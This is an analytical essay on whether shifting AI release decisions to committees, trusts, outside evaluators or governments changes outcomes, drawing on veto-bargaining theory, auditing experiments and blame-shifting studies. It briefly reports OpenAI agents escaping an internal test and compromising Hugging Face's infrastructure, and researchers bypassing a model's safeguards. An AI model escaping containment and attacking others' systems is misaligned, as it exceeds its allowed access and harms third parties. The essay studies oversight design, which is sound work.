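# When changing who decides actually changes what is decided about AI risk

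## What it means to move a decision about AI risk to someone else

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their managers make decisions that can put people outside the company at risk, and some of these companies have responded to worries about this by giving someone else a say, such as a committee, a trust or an outside evaluator. An authority-shifting safeguard is any rule that does this. The original decider is whoever would decide without the safeguard, usually the chief executive and the managers, and the new decider is whoever gains authority under it. Sometimes the safeguard changes what the company does, and sometimes it changes only who formally makes the decision.

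OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it had to decide whether to release its new model Astra, and if so when, to whom and with what safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model had reached the level of hacking ability that the company labels "Critical". With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that label. The same skill could also help people who defend networks find the flaws first.

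Several people or bodies could make the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, assigns it to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The board of directors could decide instead, or a committee with a narrower brief, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Anthropic has a trust that picks most of its directors, and a company could in principle let a trust rule on releases directly. An outside body of testers or a government could also make the decision.

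### The company and its risky decisions

A board of directors, normally elected by shareholders, oversees a company and can dismiss its chief executive. Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty in someone else's interest. In an ordinary company, they owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, which makes it hard to justify giving up large profits for the safety of people outside the company.

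A public benefit corporation loosens the constraint. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm. The duty allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, so a board could probably defend either releasing a model or waiting.

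Release is the most visible risky decision, but not the only one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training is part of the research stage, and it can be risky even though nobody outside the company has the model yet. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts how in the summer of 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) got out of an internal test onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. By late September, OpenAI's position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

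In the second stage, internal use, staff work with a model before the public can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during limited use by staff, in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to it.

Smaller decisions come before all of these. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that the OpenAI staff investigating strange behaviour by agents traced it to the test on June 27 and advised that nobody needed to halt the test. A veto over releases alone would not have covered that decision.

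### From advice to full transfer

A company can hand over more or less of a decision, and the least it can do is let someone else advise on it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results for each covered model and recommends what to do. The chief executive can reject the recommendation or decide without one, because under OpenAI's framework the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Outsiders can also be advisers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

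Notice means the original decider must keep someone else informed. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to require regular briefings for its trust. According to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the same revision let the trust request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This goes a little beyond notice because the trust can start an inquiry, but it does not let the trust hold back a model.

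The power to appoint the people who decide affects decisions indirectly and does not determine whether a particular model is released. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, and that OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Anthropic's prospectus for its November 2026 stock market listing leaves unclear who has the final say over a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board.

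If the new decider does nothing, a right to object lets the act go ahead, while a requirement of approval stops it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes, including a halt to a release, even for a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. That reads like a right to object, but Not For Private Gain describes it as an effective approval right. It also criticizes OpenAI for not making public how it interprets the "safety and security" decisions to which the right applies.

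The clearest case of required approval in practice comes from the US government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 under export controls, then on June 26 lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also reports that OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model the same day to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI's case was odd because no statute required the approval. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements and says the company complied under protest.

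Full transfer, the furthest-reaching form, gives the new decider the decision from the start, and the company's managers can only supply evidence and argue. The United States has no standing arrangement of this kind for AI releases. Perez finds that Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI systems, that state laws require reporting, assessment or disclosure, and that the executive order of June 2026 explicitly does not authorise mandatory clearance before release.

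This ranking measures legal strength rather than effect. An adviser whom the chief executive always follows may alter more releases than a committee that never uses its veto. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more strictly, excluding warning, auditing and recommending. Their definition is reasonable, but it is less useful for finding out whether decisions change, because warnings sometimes change them.

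### The counterfactual test

The test is a comparison. Hold the proposed act fixed, hold the facts fixed, and change only the decider. Does the company act differently?

Let *a* be a risky act that the managers propose and *f* the facts about it. O(*a*, *f*) is what the company would do if the original decider had the last word, and N(*a*, *f*) is what it does under the safeguard. A safeguard is relocating if N and O agree on every risky proposal that comes up. It is outcome-changing if the company refuses, delays or alters some risky acts that would otherwise have gone ahead unchanged. A safeguard that changes only one decision in ten is still outcome-changing, so judging its effect also requires knowing how often it changes decisions and in which cases.

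The facts are what is true of the model and its dangers, whether or not either decider knows it. If the new decider refuses because it ran a test that the managers never ran, the refusal therefore counts as an effect of the safeguard. The baseline is what the chief executive would have done under the company's own policy, which may include a commitment to halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments among the features that company policies share. Holding the proposal fixed leaves out the effect of anticipation, since managers who expect a refusal may bring a safer plan in the first place. To capture that effect, one has to ask what they would have proposed with nobody to satisfy.

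Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's managers propose to release Astra in two weeks with a particular filter. If a committee studies the test results and approves the plan, someone else has made the decision but the outcome is the same. If the committee insists on another month of testing that the managers would have skipped, it has changed the outcome, even if the release then goes ahead otherwise as planned. But if it demands a stronger filter that the engineers had already scheduled, the minutes will record an intervention even though the public gets the same release it would have got anyway.

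The events of June 2026 come fairly close to a real decision being made twice. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

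The facts had shifted slightly in between, because the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. But Anthropic had reviewed what it believed to be the same report. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that a narrow bypass justified recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. The two deciders thus reached opposite answers about the same model and, as far as anyone outside the government can tell, from the same evidence. Such a difference depends on four conditions: the new decider must want something different, learn the facts independently, be able to act in time and be able to enforce its decision.

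### Titles and records of disagreement

The Emirati technology company G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees all its frontier model operations. Its members are the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. There is nothing improper about a committee of executives, but an outsider cannot tell from the board's impressive name whether those four would ever refuse something their fellow managers wanted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gave G42 90 per cent for having a risk committee at management level and zero for naming an owner for each key risk.

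A record of disagreement looks more promising. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions. He also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which reports the testimony, finds it encouraging but notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

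We don't know what the managers would have done on their own. The absence of pushback is equally consistent with managers giving way to the committee and with managers already planning to wait. Companies do stop on their own, as OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model suggests. If a committee ordered a pause that managers were about to make anyway, the record would show a stop even though the committee had made no difference. I therefore count Kolter's testimony as some evidence that timing changed, but as very little evidence about whether any model became safer.

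A record with few or no stops is just as hard to interpret, because managers may have dropped their worst plans before anyone had to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed. That figure comes closer to the counterfactual test, but it needs a baseline, since some of those decisions would have changed without the challenge.

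### Changed decisions and better ones

A new decider who refused every proposal would easily pass the counterfactual test, but would also keep safe and useful models from the people they could benefit. Perez uses the stop button beside an escalator to illustrate the risks of both failing to stop something dangerous and stopping something safe. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing it without cause can also injure people.

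Suppose managers would approve 100 releases, five of them dangerous, and a new decider blocks four of the dangerous ones and ten of the safe ones. If a dangerous release does harm *H* and blocking a safe one denies the public a benefit *B*, these fourteen changed decisions do good on balance when 4*H* is greater than 10*B*, or *H* is more than 2.5 times *B*. For a model that might help someone cause mass deaths, *H* easily exceeds that threshold, and a good deal of overblocking may be worth accepting. But a decider who blocks the same ten safe releases and none of the dangerous ones has changed ten decisions, all for the worse.

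The Fable case shows how hard it is to estimate such numbers for a real decision. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and the model returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported bypass over 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If these findings are right, the order improved safety little, while making the model unavailable for almost three weeks and more obstructive afterwards.

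This account comes from the company that the government overruled, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding to weigh against it. The order plainly changed the outcome, but whether it improved the outcome remains open. Anthropic itself wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

Whether a safeguard changes a decision or just moves it to someone else also matters for blame. A company may cite a safeguard as a reason to be blamed less for risks it still imposes, but that reason is weak if the company would have imposed the same risks without it.

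## Four conditions and how they combine

A new decider may meet some of the four conditions and fail others. A committee might want to refuse a dangerous release but hear about it too late, or it might refuse in time but the managers can go ahead anyway. A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly these failures add up.

Take 100 dangerous acts that a company's managers would approve if they had the last word, and suppose that an outside trustee has the authority to refuse them. The share she stops is *d* × *i* × *t* × *s*, where:

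- *d* is the share of the acts that she would refuse if she knew the facts;
- *i* is the share of those acts about which she learns enough to refuse;
- *t* is the share of the acts remaining after *d* and *i* on which she can act before it is too late;
- *s* is the share of her resulting refusals that hold.

Stopping an act includes delaying or changing it so that it is no longer dangerous.

Let *d* be 0.6, *i* 0.5, *t* 0.5 and *s* 0.8. The trustee would refuse 60 of the 100 acts if she were informed. She learns enough about 30 of those, and can act in time on 15. The managers or shareholders get around three of her refusals, which leaves 12. Although each of the four numbers is at least 0.5, 88 dangerous acts go ahead. If all four were 0.8, she would still stop only 41.

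These shares can be multiplied without assuming that the conditions are independent, because each share counts only the cases that got through the step before. Measuring each share over all 100 acts and then multiplying would be a mistake. Suppose we know only that the trustee learns enough about 50 of the 100. Those 50 might include all 40 acts she would have approved anyway, leaving just 10 of the 60 she would refuse. Or all 50 might be among the 60. With *t* and *s* unchanged, she stops four acts in the first case and 20 in the second. Managers have most reason to keep quiet about the plans they expect her to refuse, so *i* is probably lower than the rate at which she hears about the company's plans in general.

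### Where an improvement helps most

Perfecting one condition at a time, and leaving the other three alone, gives these results:

| Condition | Starting value | Acts stopped out of 100 if it rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse if informed (*d*) | 0.6 | 20 |
| Learns enough (*i*) | 0.5 | 24 |
| Can act in time (*t*) | 0.5 | 24 |
| Refusal holds (*s*) | 0.8 | 15 |

The smallest factor offers the largest gain, because raising a factor to 1 divides the total by that factor's old value. Raising a factor from 0.5 to 1 doubles the number of acts stopped, while raising one from 0.8 to 1 adds only a quarter. If the holder of a veto hears about most risks too late, a company that concentrates on making the veto legally secure is working on the wrong condition.

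The product also can't be larger than its smallest factor. The company could replace the trustee with a close ally of the chief executive, and give the ally every test result, months of notice and a veto that nobody can override. If the ally would refuse only five in 100 dangerous acts (*d* = 0.05), the safeguard stops five. The first trustee stopped 12, despite often being uninformed or late and sometimes being overruled by the company.

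One limitation of the table is that changing one factor may change another. Suppose the company starts telling the trustee about all 60 acts she would refuse, but she learns about the extra 30 only after they have happened. Then *i* rises to 1, but *t* falls to 0.25 because she can still act on only 15 of the 60, and she stops the same 12 as before. Some improvements may also be harder to make than others. Changing a reporting deadline may be much easier than finding a trustee who wants something different from the managers.

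### Safe acts blocked by mistake

The same trustee will sometimes refuse safe acts. Suppose that out of 100 proposed releases, five are dangerous and 95 are safe, and that she tries to block 5 per cent of the safe ones. With *t* and *s* as before, she blocks an average of 1.9 safe releases and 0.6 dangerous ones. Her interventions do more good than harm only if a dangerous release does at least 3.2 times as much damage as blocking a safe one.

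Making her faster and harder to overrule does not improve this ratio. If *t* and *s* both rise to 1, she stops 1.5 dangerous releases and 4.75 safe ones, and the break-even point stays at 3.2, because speed and legal force increase her correct and mistaken refusals in the same proportion. Better information can improve her judgement. If she learned enough about every dangerous release and this also cut her mistaken refusals from 5 per cent to 2, she would stop 1.2 dangerous releases and 0.76 safe ones, even with her original speed and force.

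Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that mission guardians at AI companies may do too much, although the usual worry is that they will do too little. These guardians are self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. Investors can't replace them, and because the mission is open-ended, the company can't design pay that rewards them for serving it well. Fried and Reiter count the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's among the guardians that hurt investors and set back their own cause. A high *d* is therefore a good sign only if the decider is much less inclined to refuse safe acts than dangerous ones.

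### Proposals written with a veto in mind

So far the managers have proposed the same acts whoever was deciding. In practice they will learn what the trustee tends to refuse and change their plans before she sees them. Political scientists have studied this most closely in the case of the US president, who can veto bills that Congress passes. Members of Congress may soften a bill they expect the president to veto, or not write it at all. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, calls such adjustments "anticipation effects".

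The underlying theory comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In its model, an official, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, a fall-back budget applies, which the official does not control. Voters will accept any budget they like at least as much as the fall-back, so the official proposes the largest one that a majority will accept.

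*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) sets out a version of the model in which all the options lie on a line. For an AI company, the line could run from 0 (no release) to 100 (immediate release without safeguards). The managers want 100. The trustee prefers a cautious release at 30 and dislikes each point of distance from it equally, in either direction. If she refuses a proposal, the company releases nothing, which is 30 points from her ideal. She will therefore accept anything up to 60, which is 30 points away on the other side. The managers know this, so they propose 60 and she approves it.

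In general, if the approver's ideal is *p* and a refusal leads to *q*, with *q* below *p*, she accepts proposals up to 2*p* − *q*. Managers who want more risk than she does propose either that limit or their own ideal, whichever is lower. The trustee in the example never refuses anything, yet her veto lowers the release from 100 to 60. If her ideal had been 50, she would have accepted 100, and the veto would have changed nothing. She would approve every proposal in both cases, so you can't tell from a record of approvals whether a veto has affected what managers propose.

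The managers also keep most of the advantage. They can push the trustee to the point where approving is barely better for her than refusing, and the worse the fall-back is for her, the further they can push. If a refusal would leave an older model on sale at a risk of 10, which she prefers to having no model at all, her limit drops from 60 to 50. Romer and Rosenthal pointed to Oregon, where the fall-back for a school district depended on a base linked to its spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. Voters in a district with a low base had a worse fall-back, so under the model they should approve more spending. AI managers could make refusal worse for the trustee by signing customers or announcing a launch date before they ask for approval.

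If everyone knew what everyone else wanted, there would be no vetoes, because nobody would propose something sure to fail. Refusals happen when the proposer misjudges the approver. Suppose the managers suspect that the trustee is stricter than she seems, with an ideal of 20 and therefore a limit of 40. They can propose a safe 40 or gamble on 60. Under Cameron and McCarty's formula, they gamble if they put the chance that she is strict below one in three. A refusal is then evidence of a bad guess, and the number of refusals is a poor measure of the veto's power.

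The American record fits this pattern. Cameron reports that between 1945 and 1992 presidents vetoed only about 2 per cent of the bills Congress passed, though the figure reached 20 per cent for very important bills when the opposing party controlled Congress. *Introduction to SAPs*, a guide to the White House's written statements on pending bills, reports that George W. Bush issued 32 veto threats and vetoed nothing in the Congress of 2003 and 2004, so anyone counting only vetoes would have missed his use of the power.

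Anticipation depends on the same four factors, because managers have reason to adjust their plans only if they believe that the trustee would object, find out, act in time and prevail. If they correctly foresee all 12 of her refusals and make those plans safe beforehand, there are no refusals on record, but the safeguard has still stopped 12 dangerous acts. They may change more than 12 plans if they can't tell which ones she would catch. They may also respond by telling her less, which lowers *i*, so the safeguard stops fewer dangerous acts than originally calculated.

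The new decider may also hold back for fear of being overruled or removed. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can amend the trust that appoints most of the directors, and so presumably dismiss the trustees. Fried and Reiter assume that fear of this will deter the directors the trust appoints from pursuing the mission in ways that such a majority strongly opposes. Directors who hold back refuse fewer acts, so *d* falls even if the shareholders never overturn a decision and *s*, the share of refusals that hold, looks perfect.

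### Finding out whether an unused veto matters

One way to detect anticipation is to compare successive drafts. In *Why President Trump may threaten vetoes on spending bills*, Hassell and Kernell (2016) describe their study of 989 riders, unrelated provisions that members of Congress attach to annual spending bills in the hope that the president will have to accept them. They estimated that a veto threat raised the chance of Congress removing a rider before final passage from 18 per cent to 58 per cent. This is good evidence that an unused veto can change a text, but less direct evidence about silent vetoes, because the president had said what he objected to. The president also chose which riders to threaten, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

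Drafts don't show the plans that people abandon. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined 443 bills and recorded whether the president had threatened a veto, whether Congress had made a concession that answered his objection, and whether he then signed. At least two people coded each bill separately, and they agreed on the concessions 91 per cent of the time. But the sample contained only bills that Congress had passed. The researchers acknowledge that threats may also have kept some bills from passing and that their data can't measure this.

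An AI company would have the same gap in its records. The most useful document would be a release plan that the managers wrote before they knew the committee's views, which could be compared with the plan they carried out. Even that comparison would eventually understate the committee's effect, because managers who have dealt with a committee for a year will write their first drafts with it in mind.

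Delays can be easier to date than changes of content. Hassell and Kernell found that veto threats made a Senate filibuster (an attempt to block a vote by prolonging debate) 14 per cent more likely. The threats also made the Senate 19 per cent more likely to fail to pass the spending bill by itself and leave it for negotiators from both chambers. But nobody can attribute a delay to a veto without knowing the original timetable. The two formal requests for delay that Zico Kolter described in court would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI published the release dates its managers had in mind before the requests.

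The best evidence compares behaviour before and after a veto was created. Cameron complains that this is impossible for the American presidency, since every president has had the power. A change in Israeli company law allows such a comparison. Many Israeli companies have a controlling shareholder who also draws a salary as an executive, or whose relatives do. Before 2011, a third of the minority shareholders had to approve such pay, and their approval lasted indefinitely. The reform required approval by a majority of them and a new vote every three years.

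In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2020) followed executives at 554 companies from 2008 to 2015. They used executives with no tie to the controlling shareholder as a comparison group, since the reform did not change how companies approved their pay. The controllers and their relatives earned 13 to 17 per cent less than they would have without the reform. Their pay hardly moved, with the median staying at about a million shekels, so a before-and-after comparison that left out the other executives would have missed the effect.

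Some of this came from plans that changed before the vote. Rami Levy, who controlled and ran a supermarket chain, halved his bonus to win the minority's support. Of the 773 approvals under the new rule, 36 per cent came with a pay cut, about twice the rate for other kinds of approval. Controllers and their relatives became about 50 per cent more likely to give up their pay or leave their posts. The three-year deadline was important to the study because it forced companies to ask for a vote, which, as Fried and colleagues note, they normally do only when they expect to win.

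For an AI company, a similar test would compare decisions that a committee can block with decisions at the same company that it can't, before and after the committee gained that power. A company releases only a few major models a year, and each is more capable than the last, so the test would probably show only large effects. It would still be more informative than counting vetoes.

### Risks that move elsewhere

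Stopping an act at one company does not necessarily remove the risk, because another act may replace it, even within the same company. Fried and colleagues checked whether controlling shareholders made up for lower pay by doing other deals with their own companies. Among 108 firms with data, the value of such deals fell by about half relative to the firms' assets. The researchers want better data before drawing firm conclusions, but the result makes sense because the reform had also given minority shareholders a veto over most of those deals. A safeguard that covers fewer acts leaves more ways around it. If a committee can block public releases but not internal use, managers may respond to a refusal by giving the model to more of their own staff.

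Rivals are the larger problem. Suppose that other companies take half of the risks that the trustee refuses. Of the 12 dangerous acts she stopped, six now happen elsewhere, so only six are prevented. If the rivals are also less careful and each of those six acts does twice as much damage, the benefit disappears. The same calculation applies when managers drop a plan because they expect her to refuse it, since a rival can take up that plan just as easily.

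Fried and Reiter think displacement will usually cancel out the good that guardians do. They argue that guardians at one or two AI firms are unlikely to benefit society much unless guardians become common across the industry, because "unguarded" firms will rush to seize the profitable opportunities that "guarded" ones give up. They also doubt that guardians will become common. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both suffered public meltdowns, which Fried and Reiter expect will discourage most other companies from copying them.

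The argument is strongest for a product that several companies could sell and that customers will buy from any of them. It is weaker for accidents. When OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, the danger came from how the company ran the test. If a committee had stopped that test, no competitor would have had a commercial reason to run a badly contained one in its place. Much of the risk in training and internal use seems to be of this kind, so a safeguard at a single company could keep most of its value there.

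Even for products, a refusal may create a useful delay. If the company that refuses is ahead of its rivals, the dangerous ability reaches the public only when one of them catches up. With a model as good at hacking as Astra, a few months could let defenders repair many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. But a company that is level with its competitors delays very little by holding back, and one that often holds back may lose the lead that made its refusals useful.

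A refusal can also set an example. Rivals may adopt a test or filter once one company has shown that it works. Fried and Reiter's prediction about governance does not rule this out, because rivals can do it without giving guardians any authority. How often this happens is an empirical question. A refusal could also make competitors less cautious if they see the company lose customers afterward.

Rules that bind every firm would deal with displacement more directly. This is consistent with Fried and Reiter's reasoning, because they are pessimistic about an industry in which only some companies have guardians. If one authority can refuse the same dangerous act at every company in a country, no domestic rival can profit from another's restraint, and the risk can move only to developers abroad.

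## Whether the new decider wants something different

Rules that bind every company still need someone to apply them, and that person may want much the same things as the managers. In the earlier example, an outside trustee who knew the facts would have refused 60 dangerous acts out of 100, and an ally of the chief executive only five. The two differ in how much of the profit and the harm each feels.

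Suppose an act earns the company a profit *P* and does expected harm *H* to people outside it. A decider who feels a fraction *a* of the profit and a fraction *b* of the harm approves the act if *aP* is greater than *bH*, or equivalently if *H*/*P* is less than *a*/*b*. If managers feel 1 per cent of the profit, through their shares, and 0.5 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits, bad press and conscience, they approve any act whose expected harm is less than twice its profit.

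A trustee with a hundredth of the managers' shares and a hundredth of their exposure to blame decides every case as they would, because her limit is still two. A trustee who feels 0.1 per cent of the profit and 0.2 per cent of the harm has a limit of one half, so she disagrees with the managers about every act that does between half and twice as much harm as it earns. A trustee who felt some of the harm and none of the profit would refuse anything that carried a risk, including many releases worth making.

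### What sets a decider's limit

Managers who appoint the new decider can pick someone whose limit is already close to theirs. She will then sincerely agree with them without being pressured.

Pay can change the limit of whoever holds the post. Shares raise *a*, but a fixed fee does so only if the payer can withhold the next one. The power to remove someone matters most when that person disagrees with the managers and wants to stay, and matters little when they are about to leave anyway. Fried and Reiter had this power in mind when they predicted that directors appointed by Anthropic's trust would avoid provoking a large majority of shareholders.

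Blame accounts for much of *b*, but people also blame deciders for things they did not cause. In *Why Blame?*, Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013) had one participant choose between a lottery and a safe asset on behalf of another. The recipient got the proceeds, then divided money between the chooser and a third person. Recipients blamed the chooser for how the lottery turned out, even if the chooser had picked the safe asset. A trustee who blocks a release could be blamed in the same way if a rival launches a similar model and earns a lot of money. Investors would know how much her caution had cost them, but the people she protected from an accident would probably never find out.

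### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Companies have long tried to solve this problem by appointing independent directors, who usually have no job at the company and no large business dealings with it. *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 2002) found that large American companies with more independent boards did not perform better. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but there was no evidence that this helped.

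Performance here means how well the company did for its owners, so the study doesn't show whether independent directors refuse more acts that endanger outsiders. There is no particular reason to expect them to, because an independent director of an ordinary company has the same duty to the company and its shareholders as any other director, and often holds shares too.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) offers one explanation for the disappointing results. It measures the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that they may owe the chief executive their seats. As this share rose, chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay also rose, but its link to company performance did not strengthen to match. The share of directors who were both independent and appointed before the chief executive predicted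 a board's vigilance better than the usual count of independent directors.

Successful chief executives stay long enough to see more of their boards replaced, so loyalty may not explain the whole pattern. But the measure is easy to apply to an AI company because it needs only the dates on which people took up their posts. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would score badly, since the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members. The dates are also worth checking at OpenAI's foundation, whose board overlaps with the company's. The measure is less informative about Anthropic's trustees, who elect their own successors.

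### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on incentives comes from environmental auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The plant chose and paid its auditor. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, but their more immediate worry was losing clients if they reported honestly.

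Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. Each selected plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.

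Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, these back-checks also determined the auditors' pay. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The remaining plants continued to hire their own auditors.

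Towards the end, the researchers ran the same checks at a sample of those remaining plants. The plants' auditors had reported 93 per cent of them as within the legal limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, but the researchers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the researchers' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 per cent of readings.

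The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. It did not eliminate them, and suspiciously many readings still fell just below the limit. The drop was not due to better auditors, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system.

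The researchers surveyed plants about six months after the last audit and found that actual pollution had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from honest reports. The regulator threatened to close, or cut off power to, more than 70 per cent of plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but under 10 per cent of those that exceeded it by less than half. The size of the average fall is less certain than its direction, since a few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. Capping extreme readings at the 99th percentile reduces the estimate to 0.11.

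The experiment changed all four sources of incentive at once. Random assignment meant that a plant could no longer choose its auditor or dismiss one it disliked, the central pool replaced the plant as payer, and the back-checks exposed auditors to blame for false reports. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, relative to the other plants, when auditors began to receive a bonus for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

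They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take money from the plant for a lenient report. With back-checks alone, plants could still rehire auditors known for leniency. An AI company that paid its outside evaluators from an independent fund but still chose them itself would therefore have copied only part of what worked.

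The auditors also had no authority over the plants. They decided what to report, and the pollution fell because a regulator that could shut a plant down read their reports. Honest evaluators of AI models might achieve much less if nobody who reads their findings wants to stop a release.

### Moving the blame and keeping the result

A company may also transfer a decision so that someone else takes the blame. Economists study this with dictator games, in which one player divides money and the others must accept the division. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), some players repeatedly decided how much to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less from the agents, and in many cases close to nothing. The players could choose whom to hire, so an agent who wanted the work had a reason to be stingy.

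In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide, each point worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40). One player, the dictator, could give everyone five points, or could take nine, give nine to a second player and leave one each for the two receivers. In some versions, the dictator could instead pass the choice to the second player, who had the same money at stake. A receiver could also, in some versions, spend one point to destroy up to seven of the others' points.

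When punishment was possible, dictators who had to decide for themselves chose the fair division 63 per cent of the time. In groups where dictators could pass the choice on, the result was fair 61 per cent of the time. More than half of those dictators passed it on, and 12 of the 20 players who received it (60 per cent) chose the fair division. The samples were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. But the similar rates are what the model predicts when both deciders have the same pay and face the same punishment.

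Handing over the choice did shift the blame. Dictators lost an average of 4.27 points in punishment when they chose the unfair division themselves, but only 1.31 when the second player chose it. They seem to have expected this, since 56 per cent handed over the choice when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they couldn't. Dictators who handed it over also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. In another version, dictators could leave the decision to a die, and even that reduced their punishment for an unfair result from 4.64 points to 2.98.

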